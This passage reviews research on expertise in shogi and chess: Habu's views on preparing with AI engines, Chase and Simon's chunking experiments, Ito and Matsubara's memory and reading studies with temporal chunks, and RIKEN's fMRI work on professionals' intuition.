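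Programs are also no longer weak in the opening. Engines with larger networks are considered especially good there, and faster engines with smaller networks are considered better in the endgame. Developers now train the small networks on the large ones' evaluations, and engines build their own collections of opening moves by playing against themselves. Professionals now study the moves of engines, whose predecessors learned from professionals' examples.

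### Preparing with AI

Shogi broadcasts now show an engine's score and its expected line of play. Sasaki and Seki think this falls short of commentary because the audience sees how good a move is but not why. Professionals who prepare with an engine have the same problem and more at stake.

In April 2026 Habu wrote in *AIと未知* ("AI and the Unknown") that almost all professionals use AI in some way. When an opponent played a move they hadn't prepared for, he wrote, players who had worked everything out for themselves could keep thinking from what they knew, like climbers going up a mountain step by step. Players who have left the thinking to AI can feel as if they have been dropped by helicopter at 1,000 metres and told to climb from there. They no longer know where they are or which way to go, and even experienced professionals become more likely to make mistakes.

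He therefore thinks players should learn the move, why it is good, and how the analysis arrived at it. This extends a concern he had in 2012 for people who would later study the record, because conclusions were already appearing without the games that had led to them. The missing steps can also hurt the player who relies on the conclusion.

Habu believes that someone who brings their own questions to AI and keeps going back and forth with it could improve without a teacher, and he thinks it quite possible that they could learn in half a year what used to take five. This is a guess, and he says he is still finding out by trial and error how best to use AI himself. He also suggests sometimes working without it, either by facing an unfamiliar position alone or by debating one with other people and making mistakes together, though he doesn't claim that AI weakens human thinking.

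## The book's place in expertise research and its reception

Ito and Matsubara's research on shogi players grew out of earlier research on chess players. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players of different strengths to think aloud while they chose a move. He found no large differences in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they read. According to *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973), masters perhaps examined even fewer possibilities than weaker players, but they were very good at coming up with the right moves to examine, while weaker players spent much of their time on the consequences of bad ones.

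De Groot did find a large difference in memory. After looking at an unfamiliar position for five seconds, a master could typically put 23 or 24 pieces out of 25 back in place. Players below master level did much worse.

### Chunks in chess

William Chase and Herbert Simon, of Carnegie Mellon University, repeated the memory test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each player looked at a position from a real game for five seconds, then rebuilt as much of it as possible on an empty board. These are the average numbers of pieces they placed correctly at the first attempt:

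| Player | Middle game (24–26 pieces) | Endgame (12–15 pieces) |
|---|---|---|
| Master | 16 | 8 |
| Club player | 8 | 7 |
| Beginner | 4 | 4 |

When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. A better general memory would have helped with the random positions too, so the master's advantage came from knowing chess.

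Their explanation starts from the fact that people can keep only a handful of items in mind for a few seconds. If a master has room for five items and remembers twenty pieces, each item must contain about four pieces. Chase and Simon called such a group a chunk. A castled king with three pawns in front might be one chunk for a master but four separate pieces for a beginner.

To find where one chunk ended and the next began, they timed the pauses between the pieces each player put down. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other tended to be related, for example because they defended each other or were neighbouring pawns of the same colour. After a longer pause, the next piece usually had little to do with the last. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks were pawn chains, castled-king positions or clusters of pieces of one colour.

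The results only partly fitted the theory. In middle-game positions the master's chunks were larger, as expected, averaging 2.5 pieces against the beginner's 1.9. But the master also recalled more chunks, 7.7 against 5.3, although his short-term memory was supposedly no bigger. Chase and Simon suggested that he might group chunks into larger patterns, or fill in part of the board from his knowledge of typical positions.

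Chunks could also explain how good moves come to mind. If a player has learned a suitable move along with each familiar pattern, recognising the pattern brings up the move. Simon and a colleague estimated that an expert needs between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns. Such a store of patterns could supply Habu's two or three candidate moves before he starts reading ahead.

### The memory test in shogi

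The chess results might not have applied to shogi, because shogi pieces are flat and all one colour, and a player has to remember the pieces in hand as well as those on the board. Ito, Matsubara and Grimbergen tested this in *Cognitive Science Approach to Shogi Playing Processes (1)* (2002) with three beginners of about eighth kyu, three strong amateurs of about third dan and three top professionals of eighth dan.

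In the first test the players could look at each position for as long as they liked. The professionals needed less than twenty seconds for almost every position and put 98.8 per cent of the pieces back correctly, which is about one mistake in every two positions. One position took a professional about six seconds and a beginner about a minute. Eye cameras worn by the players recorded the beginner looking at most of the board and stopping at many places. The professional's eyes never rested on one spot for as long as a fifth of a second and hardly went near the edges, yet he or she rebuilt the position without a mistake.

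Ito and colleagues took this to mean that the professional filled in the unseen parts from knowledge. The professional may also have seen some of them with peripheral vision. Chase and Simon had warned that eye movements show roughly where a person is looking but not which pieces they take in.

The players also rebuilt positions differently. A beginner started at the edge and put the pieces down one at a time. An amateur worked in groups, such as the "castle" of generals that protects a king. A professional tended to place a few key pieces first and then the rest in no particular order, as though the whole position were one picture.

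For the second test the researchers cut the viewing time to three seconds, compared with five in the chess experiments. The professionals still remembered nearly everything, including the pieces in hand, and got almost 90 per cent right even sixty moves into a game. The beginners got 50 to 65 per cent right, but they were probably guessing some of the time, because they placed most of the pieces without confidence. De Groot had found that chess players could get more than 44 per cent right just by setting up a typical position. With positions made by random legal moves, everyone did badly and the strong players lost most of their advantage, as in chess.

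Ito and colleagues cautioned that an afterimage may have raised the professionals' three-second scores, because the empty board appeared on the screen immediately after the position. They also had only half a day with each professional and did not test positions beyond the sixtieth move, where the professionals might have started to struggle.

The researchers were most interested in a difference between the amateurs and the professionals in the memory test. The amateurs were as accurate as the professionals in the opening but fell behind from the middle game onwards. The amateurs explained that castles and other standard formations had often broken up by then, so knowing them helped less. The professionals said that a late position was still a shogi position like any other. From this, the researchers suspected that professionals understand a position partly through how the game reached it.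 A memory test couldn't show whether this was true, so they studied how players choose a move.

### Reading ahead and temporal chunks

Ito, Matsubara and Grimbergen (2004), in *A Cognitive Science Approach to Shogi Playing Processes (2)*, asked players of different strengths for the next move in a set of positions, and recorded what they said and where they looked. The stronger players read further ahead than the weaker ones and read more in total, a difference de Groot did not find among chess players.

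The English summary of the paper describes the experts' search as "wider and deeper", but "wider" is misleading if it suggests more candidate moves. In a 2002 report on the breadth and depth of reading, Ito, Matsubara and Grimbergen had found that players of around amateur first dan read most widely and that stronger players read more narrowly and deeply. Ito, Takano and colleagues (2012), in *Changes in Cognitive Processes upon Learning Mini-Shogi*, later summarised the 2004 results in the same way:

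| | Beginners | Club players | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the position | slow | fast | very fast |
| Area covered by the eyes | wide | narrow | very narrow |
| Thinking time | short | long | short |
| Candidate moves | few | many | few |
| Depth of reading | shallow | deep | deeper |

An expert can consider fewer candidates than a club player and still read more moves. For example, a club player who follows five candidates for four moves each reads twenty moves, while an expert who follows two for fifteen moves each reads thirty. Habu's two or three candidates are therefore normal for an expert, but experts' ability to read so deeply in a short time needs explaining.

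Ito and colleagues proposed that experts also remember meaningful sequences of moves as single units, which they called temporal chunks. They called Chase and Simon's groups of pieces spatial chunks. A simple example of a temporal chunk is an exchange of bishops, in which one bishop takes the other and a silver general recaptures. A beginner has to work out two moves, but an expert can think of the exchange as one step. Someone who knew many longer sequences could look twelve moves ahead in three or four steps. This would also help explain the professionals' memory for late positions, since they might recognise what the players had been in the middle of doing.

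Matsubara, in his report on the project, also calls these units causal chunks, because each move more or less forces the next. He thinks chess masters must use them too. In his view, chess researchers missed them because the lack of drops makes chess an easier game, so spatial chunks seemed to explain everything. But if temporal chunks make deep reading easier, chess masters who have them should read deeper than weaker players, and de Groot did not find this.

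The evidence is weaker for temporal chunks than for spatial ones. Chase and Simon used pauses to mark where a chunk ended, and saw the master's advantage disappear when they scrambled the pieces. Ito and colleagues inferred temporal chunks from how deeply experts read and from their ability to recognise the moves before and after a position. But a player could also read deeply because they are good at picturing a changed board or quickly reject bad replies. A more direct test would be to have players memorise sequences from real games and sequences of random legal moves, then time their pauses as they replay them.

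Matsubara also tried to put the professionals' chunks into a program. It generated the same candidate moves as a professional in the positions he had studied, but not in new ones. He concluded that it had only reproduced the professional's thinking after the fact. The head of the funding programme nevertheless praised him for successfully modelling how professionals select moves. Matsubara's own judgement seems fairer, since chunks are meant to explain how an expert copes with a position they have never seen.

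Later experiments only partly supported the idea. In the 2012 study, Ito and colleagues had nineteen students learn mini-shogi, played on a five-by-five board, for three months. They analysed the thinking of six in detail. The three who did best in the final tournament cut their average thinking time from 137 seconds to 89 and moved their eyes less, but they didn't read further ahead, going from 3.2 moves at the start to 2.9 at the end.

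Three months may be too short to learn many sequences. But the average for all six at the start was only 2.6 moves, so the three best players were already reading deeper than the others before they had practised much. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but experts may read deeply partly because people who read deeply are more likely to become experts. Comparing experts with beginners can't rule this out.

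Ito and Matsubara also helped compare shogi with go, in which players place stones to surround territory. Takahashi, Ito and colleagues found that strong go players looked over the whole board and chose moves more by the shape of the stones than by reading ahead, while strong shogi players kept their eyes near the centre and read far ahead. Takahashi, Inotsume and colleagues (2012) suggested that spatial chunks matter more in go and temporal chunks more in shogi. This is plausible, but eye movements alone can't show which kind of chunk a player uses.

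### What an expert can and can't report

Chase and Simon thought that chess players take in the board too quickly to describe the process accurately, and probably can't observe it through introspection. If so, Habu can report which moves came to mind but not what made him think of them.

Experts' theories about their own memory can also be plausible but wrong. The chess master in Chase and Simon's study recognised four of nine positions, each within a second, as coming from games he knew. He remembered those four hardly any better than the other five, with 83 per cent of the pieces correct against 79, though one would expect recognition to help.

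Even so, both groups of researchers learned from what the players told them. The master complained that some of the first positions looked unreasonable and that he couldn't get the sense of a position in mid-exchange. When Chase and Simon used positions with no exchange under way, his score rose from 62 to 81 per cent. The other two players improved by fifteen points each, so the problem he noticed had made the task harder for all three. In the shogi memory test, the professionals' remarks about late positions helped suggest that they saw each position as part of a game. The researchers would probably have taken longer to think of this from the scores alone.

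An interview is therefore useful for finding ideas to test. It can also record how one player thinks, which matters because top professionals read ahead in different ways, as Ito and Matsubara found in 2003. Research on chunks mostly describes what these players have in common, so it can't explain why Habu won more than his rivals. His own account might contain the reason, but to find out, the researchers would need to ask his rivals the same questions. Otherwise they might credit his success to a habit his rivals share.

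The differences also complicate the experiments. An average of three or four professionals who think in different ways may not describe any of them.

### Evidence from brain imaging

Wan, Nakatani, Ueno and colleagues (2011) looked for signs of intuition that didn't depend on what players said about themselves. In *The Neural Basis of Intuitive Best Next-Move Generation in Board Game Experts*, published in *Science*, they compared the brain activity of professional and amateur shogi players using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow to show which parts of the brain are active. The study was part of a project that the Japanese research institute RIKEN had started in 2007 with the Japan Shogi Association and Fujitsu.

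They first showed the players pictures for a fifth of a second each, including shogi positions, chess positions, faces and landscapes. Real shogi positions produced strong activity in the professionals' precuneus, an area near the back of the brain that helps people perceive how things are arranged in space. RIKEN's two accounts differ on the amateurs. *RIKEN News* (April 2011) reports that only the professionals showed this response, whereas RIKEN's *Revealing how experts’ minds tick* (2011) describes precuneus activity in all the players, especially strong in the professionals.

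The players then saw checkmate problems for one second each and had two seconds to choose an answer. The professionals got about 70 per cent right. Their scans showed activity in the head of the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain that researchers had associated mainly with movement and habit. The amateurs showed no clear activity there. The professionals' activity disappeared when they only had to say where the king was, so just looking at a shogi board did not cause it. Professionals with more caudate activity tended to answer more problems correctly.

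Keiji Tanaka, who led the research, concluded that years of training move part of the work from the cortex to this older structure, where it becomes quick and unconscious. This fits the idea that experts recognise good moves before they reason about them, and somewhat supports Chase and Simon's doubts about introspection. But the location of brain activity doesn't show whether a player is aware of it, or whether the player has recognised a group of pieces or a sequence of moves.

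The researchers also gave the professionals up to eight seconds for problems they had got wrong, and found no caudate activity. They attributed this to the difference between intuition and deliberate thought. However, the professionals' intuition had already failed on these problems, so the two sets differed in difficulty as well as in the time allowed.

*RIKEN News* adds that professionals and amateurs didn't differ in reading ahead, only in how fast they found the best move. This seems to contradict the 2004 experiment, but an eight-second checkmate problem leaves much less room for differences in depth than an open position with no time limit. Such a problem is also a poor model of the middle-game decisions on which Habu may spend an hour, since these may have no single correct answer.

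Wan and Tanaka also worked with Ito on the mini-shogi study. The team found that caudate activity increased over the three months in the students who scored best on quick problems, so practice may begin to change this activity long before a player becomes a professional.

### Later use of the book

Ito's later papers give little indication of how readers received the book or whether other researchers used it. The mini-shogi paper cites the 2004 journal article for its account of shogi experts and does not list the book in its references. It is also missing from the references in Ito and Kawaguchi's 2014 study of amateurs playing with a program's help and Ito's 2013 study of a go professional.

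*Chunking in Shogi* (Ito, Matsubara and Grimbergen, 2006) presented this research in English in the same year as the book. Matsubara's earlier project report also lists a paperback for general readers on human and computer thinking that he was then writing for another publisher, Kodansha.

Ito continued to combine interviews with recordings. For the 2013 study, he filmed the go professional Hirofumi Ohashi in three sessions with a program and interviewed him about the preceding months. Ohashi had already changed his mind about the program before filming began, so the recordings alone would have missed much of the change.
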